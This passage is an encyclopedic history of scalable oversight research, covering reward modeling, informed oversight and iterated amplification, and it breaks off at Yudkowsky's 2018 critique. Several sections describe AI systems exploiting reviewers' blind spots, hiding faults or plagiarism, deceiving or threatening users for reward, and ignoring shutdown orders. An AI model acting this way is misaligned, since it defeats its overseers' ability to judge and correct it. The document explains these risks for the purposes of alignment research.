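# History of the scalable oversight research agenda

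## What scalable oversight is

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research on how to give AI systems reliable feedback on work that is too expensive or too difficult for people to judge alone. It is part of alignment research, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers train today's systems partly on human judgments of their output, which works as long as the judges can recognize good output. Most adults can tell a decent summary of a news article from a poor one, but far fewer can tell whether a long proof is correct, or whether a large program does what its buyers asked for and nothing else.

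The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, whose judgments are used to train or check a system. Most proposals in the field try to use AI to help the overseer judge better. For example, one system might criticise another's work, or two systems might argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Paul Christiano made the earliest of these proposals in 2014, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic later built research programmes around those proposals and others developed from them.

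### How a system learns from feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called its policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history so far (all past actions and observations) to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, the history is the text so far and the action is the text it adds.

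Games come with a score that can serve as the reward, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not, because the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the job done. Leike and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. First, people judge examples of the agent's behaviour, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an output is. Developers then train the agent using those predictions as the reward. This saves human labour, since reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people could grade by hand. It also lets people judge results without knowing which of the agent's many steps produced them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the version in which people compare outputs.

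The weakness is that the policy trains on the prediction of a judgment, while what people want is good work. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic writes R for the reward that the training process can compute and R* for the true reward, which nobody can compute directly. The two are related by a trivial identity:

R = R* + (R − R*)

Training a model to earn a higher score from an overseer can improve its work, but it can also teach the model to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Early on, improving the work is usually the easier way to raise the score, since a program that runs is both better and rated higher than one that crashes. Once the easy improvements are gone, exploiting mistakes may be easier, provided that the model can predict them. Anthropic compares this to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks despite flaws the student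 can see. The model doesn't need to do this deliberately. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball, so that it appeared to human judges to be grasping it.

### A program too long to read

Suppose a model writes a 40,000-line program, and its reviewer has time to run the tests and read 1,000 lines closely. One version of the program is sound. Another is identical except for one function, in a file the reviewer never opens, that lets any user delete any other user's records. Both versions pass the tests, and the reviewer gives both 90 points out of 100. The reward model has no evidence to distinguish them, so training does not make the policy less likely to produce the faulty one.

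A fault can also bring a visible benefit. Suppose that by skipping the permission checks, the model finishes a feature that the reviewer can see, which earns one extra point, while a discovered fault costs 20 points. If the fault sits at a random place in the program, the reviewer finds it one time in 40, so the expected loss is half a point and the faulty program scores higher on average. The reviewer would have to read 2,000 lines to make the two versions equal. These figures are invented, but in general a fault raises the expected score whenever its visible benefit exceeds its penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Random placement is also an optimistic assumption, because reviewers have habits, and over many rounds of training the faults that survive are the ones in places where reviewers seldom look.

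In 2026, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigators had to review work that people could not assess unaided. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, did most of the transcript analysis. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, a page of running notes on the forum LessWrong, he describes over a thousand very long transcripts from agents that had run for days. Nobody could make sense of them without heavy use of AI tools. The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents under investigation, yet their reports often left out key details, contained errors or were overconfident. A reviewer inside a training run would ordinarily have far less time for each transcript than these investigators, who were working after the fact.

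### Feedback that costs too much and feedback that nobody can give

The phrase "scalable oversight" has referred to two problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for objectives that designers can evaluate, but that are too expensive to evaluate often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) used it for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where a correct judgment may be unavailable no matter how much is spent.

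*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes much the same distinction. It classes mistakes that people make through lack of time, attention or care as tractable, and the poor feedback that they give on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental. The 40,000-line program doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a reviewer could in principle read all of it over some months and might still not understand it.

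The remedies differ as well. Developers can buy more labels to reduce the effect of random disagreement, because independent errors tend to cancel out. But more labels don't correct an error that all the labellers share. If every reviewer overlooks the same kind of fault, adding reviewers only trains the reward model to overlook it more consistently. *Concrete Problems* looked mainly for ways to get more out of a small amount of good feedback. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) recommended such methods for saving data, but held that for an AI of general human-level intelligence, the issue was whether people could tell if the system was deceiving them, rather than data or effort. The post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a default view in the field that the supply of feedback is hardly a worry any more, since developers can pay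 for it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that even if some method of AI-assisted supervision could settle whether any given action is acceptable, applying it to every action of a very powerful model would be too expensive. It proposes giving most of the judging to a cheaper AI system. But cheaper judges are less accurate and typically weaker than the model they oversee, so using them again raises the question of whether the overseer is competent to judge.

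*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that a method has worked. An overseer who thinks the trained system is misbehaving may be the one who is mistaken. Bowman and colleagues get around this problem by experimenting on tasks where non-experts supervise and experts know the answers.

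### The hope that judging is easier than producing

Most methods in the field are based on the hope that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues state this as an explicit assumption. "Easier" can mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or being less difficult in the sense of computational complexity theory. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do what they cannot do themselves, then use that system to help them judge even harder tasks. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because anyone can produce a one-word answer but checking it may take weeks. For these, Leike and colleagues propose requiring an explanation with the answer, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to find.

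Jan Leike argued in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written at OpenAI, that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His most telling example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours for four people to review. In an experiment that sent papers to two committees, the committees agreed on acceptance 77 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), and committees can also agree because they share a mistake.

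Leike also gives counterexamples, in which evaluation is harder than generation. It is easier to write one's own signature than to tell whether a given signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot assess them without laboratory equipment, and many products lack the benefits their labels claim. If evaluation failed, AI training would resemble the supplement market, where producers compete on whatever the customer can see.

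*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the intuition that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. People often get this intuition from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so generalising from it to all tasks assumes the conclusion. For computer programs, Rice's theorem, which Leike cites, implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Someone writing a program can stick to constructions they understand, but a reviewer has to assess whatever code they are given. Leike grants that if reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code because of what it might do, rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding a hidden flaw.

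A reader's comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post about using AI to do alignment research, objects that selecting research for how promising it looks to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. This objection is more serious than the one from complexity theory because it applies even to easy tasks, wherever the reviewer makes predictable errors. Leike accepts that any such measure will eventually fail under optimisation, and that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He thinks imperfect measures can still be useful for a while, which is long enough if the aim is only an AI system that helps with the next round of research. OpenAI later relied heavily on this idea. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes an OpenAI team that gave itself four years to solve alignment through a trustworthy, human-level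 AI alignment researcher.

If judging is no easier than producing, AI helpers lose most of their value to the overseer, because checking a helper's criticism may take as much effort as checking the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticising a critique can be easier than writing one, which applies the hope that judging is easier to critiques themselves. If that hope fails, developers would have to rely on the system generalising well from tasks that people can judge, find a way to draw out its knowledge, or leave its work unused. Leike adds that human research would be in trouble too, since a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else of it. That is a fair point about how much science depends on evaluation, but scientists, unlike AI systems, are not normally trained for thousands of rounds in ways that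 can reward exploiting their evaluators' blind spots.

### Outer and inner alignment

Even if scalable oversight made the feedback perfect, the trained model could still have the wrong aim. Researchers call it outer alignment when the training signal rewards what people want, and inner alignment when the model adopts the intended aim rather than another that earned the same reward during training.

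If the 40,000-line program had a perfect reviewer, a model that aims to write sound code and one that aims only to pass review would both write sound code, because faults would never pass. They would earn identical rewards on every program, and their behaviour would differ only after deployment, when the reviewing stops. BlueDot Impact makes the same point about perfect feedback in general, arguing that no training covers every situation a system will meet. Leike and colleagues argue that if aligned behaviour is possible at all, some reward function exists whose optimal policies produce it. However, a system trained on finite examples need not learn an optimal policy, so the same paper treats aligning the reward model and aligning the policy as separate problems.

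Scalable oversight belongs mainly to outer alignment. On the default view described in *Quick thoughts*, it is the only useful outer alignment research left, though the post also mentions the opinion that the distinction between outer and inner alignment is a poor one. In practice, scalable oversight also bears on inner alignment. Google DeepMind's paper uses AI judges as monitors both during and after training, and a monitor might catch a model acting on the wrong aim. Bowman and colleagues want supervision to remain reliable even when a model is trying to mislead its overseers.

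### Rival names

The name has varied from the start. *Concrete Problems* uses "scalable supervision" in its abstract and "scalable oversight" in its body. Google DeepMind uses "amplified oversight", and "super-human feedback" is also in use. Greenblatt doubts that methods such as debate would scale to arbitrarily powerful models, which makes "scalable" a questionable word for them. In an online exchange he favoured "recursive oversight" for methods that rely on help from other AIs. Anthropic uses that term more narrowly, for a branch of scalable oversight in which an imperfect reward signal is used to train assistants that then help build a better signal.

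The overseer also need not be human in some recent definitions. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, define scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, allow the weaker party to be a human, a smaller model or a group of imperfect evaluators, so long as it is trustworthy. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and may surpass that supervisor. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as scalable oversight. *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* distinguishes making the overseer stronger from getting the system to generalize well from a weak overseer, but urges researchers to treat the two as a single line of research.

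Whether scalable oversight is already used in practice depends on how the term is defined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. BlueDot Impact's survey includes Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. In this method, an AI system gives feedback according to written principles. But BlueDot calls that inclusion arguable and says the field has no clear consensus on what the term covers.

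### Periods, organisations and main proposals

| Period | Organisation | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Paul Christiano; Google Brain and others | Approval-directed agents; first problem lists |
| 2016–2018 | OpenAI | Iterated amplification |
| 2017–2022 | OpenAI, at first with DeepMind | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| 2018–2020 | OpenAI; DeepMind | Debate; recursive reward modeling |
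| 2018–2023 | Ought | Factored cognition |
| 2020–2026 | Google DeepMind | Debate with AI judges; amplified oversight |
| 2021–2026 | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Eliciting latent knowledge |
| 2021–2026 | Anthropic | Constitutional AI; sandwiching; automated alignment researchers |
| 2022–2024 | OpenAI | AI-written critiques; weak-to-strong generalization |
| 2022–2026 | Universities; UK AI Security Institute | Scaling laws for oversight; new debate protocols |
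| 2024–2026 | Several AI developers | Verifiable rewards; chain-of-thought monitoring |

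## Approval-directed agents and the first problem lists, 2014–2016

Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about what he called AI control, which meant getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. Most of this early work is in informal essays. By 2016 he was publishing them on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

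### The steering problem

In *The Steering Problem* (2014), Christiano imagined a programmer who could use human-level mental abilities as black boxes, without seeing how they work. He asked whether the programmer could write a program as useful as a person who had the same abilities and wanted to help.

He gave the example of a program that runs an academic conference. The requirements for a good conference are too varied for the programmer to write down exactly. A program that imitates successful organisers can do no better than they do. If the program instead maximises its users' satisfaction, the result depends on how someone measures that satisfaction. A thorough evaluation would make the conference much more expensive, and a superficial one would produce a conference that only looks good.

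To make the question precise, Christiano imagined a human called Hugh and defined each ability by comparison with him. A question-answering system is "Hugh-level" if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A program is as useful as Hugh for a project if anyone planning to use copies of Hugh could use the program instead without spending much more time, money or labour, or doing much more harm to anything else. Christiano saw no obvious solution even with a computer that could run any algorithm in a single step, because the programmer would still have to decide what to compute.

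He later became much more optimistic about solving some versions of the steering problem. In *Recent AI safety work*, a summary of his early essays, he took this mostly as a sign that the problem did not capture the hardest parts of AI safety.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In December 2014 Christiano proposed a design that needs no definition of a good outcome. An agent called Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If r(a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a, Arthur chooses

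a* = argmax_a E[r(a)]

where E is the expectation given what Arthur knows, and "argmax" picks out the action that makes the expression largest. A goal-directed agent instead has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and chooses

a* = argmax_a E[U(outcome of a)]

Suppose Hugh tells Arthur to switch off at six o'clock, when Arthur has filed 100 of 150 invoices. If U counts filed invoices, switching off scores 100 and carrying on scores 150, so a goal-directed agent carries on. On reflection, Hugh would rate obeying at 0.9 and ignoring the instruction at 0.1, so an approval-directed agent switches off. The numbers are invented, but Christiano used a similar case, in which an agent believes it could serve its users better by ignoring an order to shut down. A programmer could add an obedience term to U, but would still have to foresee every other situation in which counting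 invoices leads to the wrong action.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. But if Hugh would rate a needless detour at 0.995, because the delay does so little harm, Arthur takes the detour.

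Christiano thought this design made the overseer's job easier. To rate an action well enough to guide Arthur, Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows, whereas rating outcomes would require him to judge entire futures, including societies unlike any that exist. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, for example, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence.

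He also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong utility function has a motive to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. Arthur would even change how it makes decisions if Hugh approved of the change. Christiano worried that a person who reflected for long enough might end up with different values, so he suggested defining approval by what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

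### An agent limited by its overseer

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. An agent that maximised its chance of winning would not be limited to those moves.

Christiano replied, in the discussion under *Recent AI safety work*, that the overseer, Hugh, can use the help of the agent, Arthur, when deciding what to approve. Arthur then maximises the approval of Hugh and Arthur working together, so the overseer improves as the agent does. With infinite computing power, the result would be an emulation of Hugh that had unlimited time and could delegate questions to copies of himself. Christiano called this "implicit bootstrapping" and developed the idea in his later schemes, ALBA and capability amplification.

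In one concrete version, the system carries out most actions immediately and sends a small share to a human operator, who scores them from −1 to 1. The operator has AI assistants that look for faults in each proposed action. Christiano had earlier wanted a slightly less intelligent program to filter what these assistants told the operator. He dropped this idea because the assistants might implicitly communicate with the filter, so its limited intelligence would no longer guarantee anything.

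The reply works only if Arthur's help is honest, but Arthur also produces its advice to win approval, so it may exploit Hugh's mistakes there too. Christiano hoped to avoid this by applying the rule to Arthur's internal reasoning as well. Arthur would then not look for ways to fool Hugh, because Hugh would not approve of that step. One reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano acknowledged a similar weakness in black-box approaches, where an AI might "know" that people are making a mistake and still not care. He did not know what algorithm could classify a person's statement as an error, even with a perfect model of that person and unlimited time to think.

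### What "scalable" meant to Christiano

Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control* calls a control technique scalable if it will keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. A technique that made future systems 1 per cent harder to deploy would be acceptable, but not one that depended on an unknown future discovery.

One of his examples of failure is a button that lets a user reward a learning system for doing what they ask. This works while the system is weak, but a world-class party planner has to produce the plan that looks best to the user, even if it knows of a better one. It may also learn to deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button. If it instead depended on party planning for its income, it would use its full ability. Imitation fails differently. A car that copies human drivers also copies their delay of hundreds of milliseconds before braking,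 no matter how good its learning algorithm becomes.

To find such failures, Christiano imagined that learning algorithms kept improving while methods for designing rewards did not. He thought this was implausible and guessed that things would turn out fine without special work on control, but he used the assumption to identify work that would help if they went less well. In slides for a talk with the same title, Christiano (2017) set the goal of finding an aligned counterpart to whatever kind of AI works best that is nearly as efficient as the original. If the aligned version performs much worse, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

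### Informed oversight

Christiano's proposal needed an overseer who could judge the agent's actions. In *Informed oversight* (March 2016), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term AI safety, explained why even an overseer smarter than the agent might be unable to do this. In her setup, an overseer B has a utility function U and wants a weaker agent A to do as well as it can according to U. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y).

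This works if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict how the estimate will be wrong. In symbols, with E_A for A's expectation:

E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every output y

If the equation holds, the output that A expects to earn the most reward is also the one it expects to be best. If A can predict that B will overrate some output, A may earn more reward by producing that output than by producing the best one.

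B can fail to meet this condition even if it is smarter than A, because A may think of things while choosing y that B does not. Suppose A has to hand in a partly completed Sudoku grid, which U values highly only if it can be completed into a full solution. A solves the whole puzzle and hands in part of it. B can find solutions, but most don't match A's grid, so B cannot tell whether that grid leads to a solution. If B gives full marks to every grid without an obvious error, A has no reason to solve the puzzle. B could check the grid in seconds if it had the rest of A's solution.

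In other cases, A has no such evidence to give. Taylor's example used a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose U values strings of characters that the function does not produce from certain short inputs. A should pick a string at random, but B can't distinguish a random string from a forbidden one. To reward A correctly, B would need to know how A chose the string. Taylor considered letting B see A's thought processes, which would give B all the information A had. But B would then have to understand how A works internally, and Taylor wanted a solution that assumed less.

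Later in 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI made informed oversight one of eight topics in a research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They illustrated it with a system that writes novels. Such a system could be much less intelligent than its human overseer and still get away with plagiarism if it reworded a book enough to defeat a text search. The overseer would recognise the copying if they compared the two books, but would first have to find the original.

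Christiano had suggested training such a system to produce a report with each action. For a novel, the report could list the works the story copies from or refers to. The system should list them even when this lowers the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form a report should take in general, because a list of books would not reveal a hidden message or another offence the designers had not considered. Training the system to report honestly is also difficult, since an overseer who can't detect plagiarism can't penalise a report for omitting it. Taylor and colleagues also reviewed methods for making AI systems more transparent, but found that none yet dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors.

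### Scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems*, published in June 2016, had authors from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Christiano. It used "scalable" mainly to refer to the resources that feedback requires. Taylor and colleagues wrote that scalable oversight dealt with resource-intensive feedback, whereas their own problem, informed oversight, dealt with complex and potentially deceptive systems, even where feedback required few resources.

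Amodei and colleagues used the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone that might belong to someone. The real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that after every training attempt. Developers therefore have to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these don't always match what the user wants.

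The paper framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drawing heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward for every episode, or attempt at the task. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward for only a few, but its performance still depends on all of them. If R_i is the reward for episode i, the agent tries to maximise

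R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n

while seeing R_i only for a small set of labelled episodes. These may be a random sample, or the agent may choose which rewards to ask for. The simplest method is to ignore the unlabelled episodes, but then learning is usually very slow. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and reliably as if every episode had a label.

An agent could do this by learning which easily obtained signals predict the real reward. The robot might find that asking the user "is the room clean?" gives nearly the same answer as a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt works almost as well. Amodei and colleagues thought this could also encourage openness, because a robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a less reliable guide to the real reward, and so loses useful information.

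They proposed the following approaches, of which the first four are forms of semi-supervised reinforcement learning:

| Approach | How it saves on evaluation |
|---|---|
| Supervised reward learning | A model learns to predict rewards and estimates those of unlabelled episodes, allowing for its uncertainty |
| Semi-supervised or active reward learning | The agent identifies important events and asks for the reward on those |
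| Unsupervised value iteration | The agent uses unlabelled episodes to improve its estimates of future reward |
| Unsupervised model learning | The agent uses unlabelled episodes to improve its model of the environment |
| Distant supervision | People give general facts or rough hints about correct decisions instead of rating them one by one |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | A top-level agent sets tasks for sub-agents and rewards them, so that only the top level relies on the scarce original reward |

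They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of episodes. Atari games would come next, which an agent might learn from a handful of rewards and the score on the screen. Researchers could then let the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one, to see whether it would exploit the difference.

Other researchers soon tested the general idea. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Finn and colleagues trained agents in some settings with a reward and others without. Their method treated the agent's own behaviour in the rewarded settings as a demonstration of the task and used it to infer the objective in the unrewarded ones. On tasks that required control directly from images, this worked better than training a model to predict the reward.

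All these methods need occasional correct evaluations. The robot loses by hiding the mess because a thorough inspection would find it. No such inspection exists for work that overseers cannot judge however much effort they spend. Bowman and colleagues took up this harder problem in 2022. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" in that later sense and describes it as a leading candidate for training agents on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks".

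Reducing the number of evaluations would still help with the harder problem, because an overseer who needs many AI assistants is expensive. If judging an action costs ten times as much as producing it, a developer who wants to spend less on oversight than on running the agent must judge fewer than one action in ten. The agent would have to learn from the other actions without labels.

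## Amplification, 2016–2018

The computation needed multiplies if an overseer's AI assistants have assistants of their own. Christiano proposed using this hierarchy only to produce training examples, then training one fast model to do what the whole hierarchy does. He developed the idea in essays from 2016 onwards and then at OpenAI, which, according to Filan (2021), he joined after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017.

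### HCH and ALBA

In January 2016 Christiano imagined giving a hypothetical person, Hugh, a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could build it, but he knew of no better way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely. He also described versions that could be built. In one, a learning algorithm predicts what Hugh would say with the algorithm's help. In another, it searches for the answer that Hugh, with the same help, would rate highest. He guessed that the rating version could use the algorithm's full ability and that the prediction version probably could not.

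HCH appears in its own definition, so many machines might satisfy that definition, some of them strange. A reader raised this objection when Christiano reposted *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). For instance, if Hugh always repeated what the machine told him, a machine that gave any answer would be imitating him perfectly. A finite tree of people avoids this problem because the people at the bottom have no machine to repeat.

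ALBA, also from 2016, was Christiano's attempt at a complete training procedure. It used copies of a trained agent to build a stronger overseer, which then trained the next agent. He published code for it and a list of known problems, in which he separated the parts he expected to fail from those that only needed improvement.

### Capability amplification

In *Capability amplification* (October 2016), Christiano addressed the step that makes an agent stronger. He proposed defining a way to turn any policy into a better one, rather than defining what a good policy is.

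Amplification turns a question-answering system A into a system A⁺, which gives whatever answer a person can produce within a time limit using A and any other tools. Suppose A cannot determine whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks A how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. A answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so the person, and therefore A⁺, answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

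To study how far this process could go, Christiano defined reachability. Write A ⪰ C if people would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy C in any situation likely to arise. Then C is reachable from A if

A⁺ ⪰ C, or some policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

Ideally, amplification could reach every policy starting from one that does nothing. An obstruction is a division of policies into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one as good as any policy in the upper group.

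In Christiano's hardest example, copies of a person who has never learned calculus have to write a textbook on general relativity, and each copy works for only one day. If no copy could understand relativity in a day, which he thought possible, the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who would have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of them understood. He thought this sounded hard, and he considered capability amplification less tractable than his other research problems and a poor choice for machine learning researchers.

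Under some simple assumptions, repeatedly amplifying a policy that does nothing leads to something very similar to HCH, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Distillation keeps the cost down. The combined scheme got its usual name, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. habryka (2018), in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, recommended her summary to readers of LessWrong. The scheme works as follows:

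1. Train a first model to answer questions as a person would.
2. Give a person a question and several copies of the current model. The person divides the question into subquestions, puts them to the copies and combines the answers. This is amplification.
3. Train a new model to give the answer directly, without the person or the subquestions. This is distillation. The new model can imitate the answers from step 2, or the person and the copies can score its answers and it can learn to earn high scores.
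4. Replace the old model with the new one and return to step 2.

If H is the person and A_n is the model after n rounds, then

A_{n+1} = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n))

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared IDA with DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests promising moves, and a slow search uses them to find better ones. Training then teaches the network to predict the search's choices, which improves the next search. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. The rules of Go determine who won, but IDA has no such external standard, so a good answer is defined only by how the person divides questions and combines the results.

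Suppose a question divides into ten subquestions, each of these into ten more, and each of those into ten again. The tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 questions, and at 15 minutes each, people would need about 278 hours to answer the one at the top. With distillation, each training example takes a person only 15 minutes:

| Round | What the new model learns to imitate | Questions in the equivalent tree | Human time without distillation |
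|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person alone | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | A person with ten calls to the round 0 model | 11 | 2.75 hours |
| 2 | A person with ten calls to the round 1 model | 111 | About 28 hours |
| 3 | A person with ten calls to the round 2 model | 1,111 | About 278 hours |

If each round needed 1,000 examples (an invented figure), all four rounds would take 1,000 hours of human work, less than answering four questions with the full tree. Afterwards, the round 3 model would answer questions by itself.

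### What the scheme assumes

IDA depends on at least these assumptions:

- **Questions decompose.** People can divide a hard question into parts that a weaker model can answer, and can keep doing so as the questions get harder.
- **Errors do not accumulate.** A few bad answers low in the tree do not spoil the answer at the top, and later rounds do not magnify them.
- **Distillation preserves alignment.** A model trained on the work of an aligned group does not acquire aims that the group lacked.

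Cotra stated the decomposition assumption in a strong form. She wrote that a person above some threshold of general ability, given unlimited time, memory and equally able helpers, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. The nonprofit Ought set out to gather evidence on this with human volunteers. Wei Dai, who often commented on Christiano's essays, suggested translation as a counterexample. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences may be able to translate a new one but have no way to break that skill into steps.

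A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach. The risk depends partly on the training method. Rewarding a model for high scores is more likely to reinforce answers that fool the overseer than training it only to imitate, although imitation may be harder to learn. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assessed the imitation and approval versions of amplification as separate proposals.

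### Reliability amplification

If each of the tree's 1,111 answers independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, and one bad answer is enough to spoil the result, the tree fails about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^1,111). In October 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification to reduce such failures. Under this scheme, three copies of an agent discuss a decision and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

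Suppose each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. Two or more of the three will be malicious about 0.03 per cent of the time, and exactly one about 3 per cent of the time, so the outcome mostly depends on whether the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals. If they always can, the failure rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. If they can only guess, it stays at about 1 per cent, because when one copy is malicious the system picks its proposal a third of the time.

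Ordinary computers correct errors in a similar way, by repeating a calculation and taking the majority answer. But unlike a calculation, which has one right answer, an open question may have 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies pick among these at random and can't agree on which are good, voting doesn't help. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a malicious superintelligence could probably dominate a discussion with two well-meaning people.

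Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think, so gains in reliability cost some capability. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to capability but multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R but subtracts Δ from capability. Alternating them can improve both if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, if each round of capability amplification multiplies failures by 10 and each round of reliability amplification divides them by 100, one reliability round offsets two capability rounds. The process then increases capability overall only if the two capability rounds add more than the reliability round removes. Christiano thought this condition plausible but far from certain.

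### Security amplification

Voting doesn't help when every copy fails for the same reason. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagined an argument that could persuade one copy of himself to sabotage the group. If ten copies heard it, all ten would become saboteurs. He called such an input an attack, and he used "security amplification" to mean the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members.

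His proposal was to divide questions so finely that nobody sees enough to be attacked. He measured the complexity of a question Q by

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the chance that a person asked to pick questions at random would come up with Q. If every harmful question is more complex than some level, and people can divide every question into pieces below that level, no member of the group ever meets an attack. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but not 10³⁰. A team of ten could check about two million a year.

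Dividing questions this finely makes a group lose skills. A group in which nobody is allowed to read a whole French sentence will translate badly, and after enough rounds it may know only that it should consult a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, provided the group could still learn what it needed from outside sources. Wei Dai objected that the same process might destroy people's understanding of corrigibility, by which Christiano meant cooperating honestly with the user and following instructions. In 2018, Christiano offered money for objections to his scheme. According to the results in *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai received $5,000 for this line of argument, and another commenter, eric_langlois, received $3,000 for a point about security amplification.

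Christiano's main method for dividing questions was meta-execution, in which people handle only small pieces of an input and pass each other references to the rest. He later added a note to his 2016 essay saying that meta-execution could not provide security on its own.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote a long criticism of the scheme, and Christiano added his replies.

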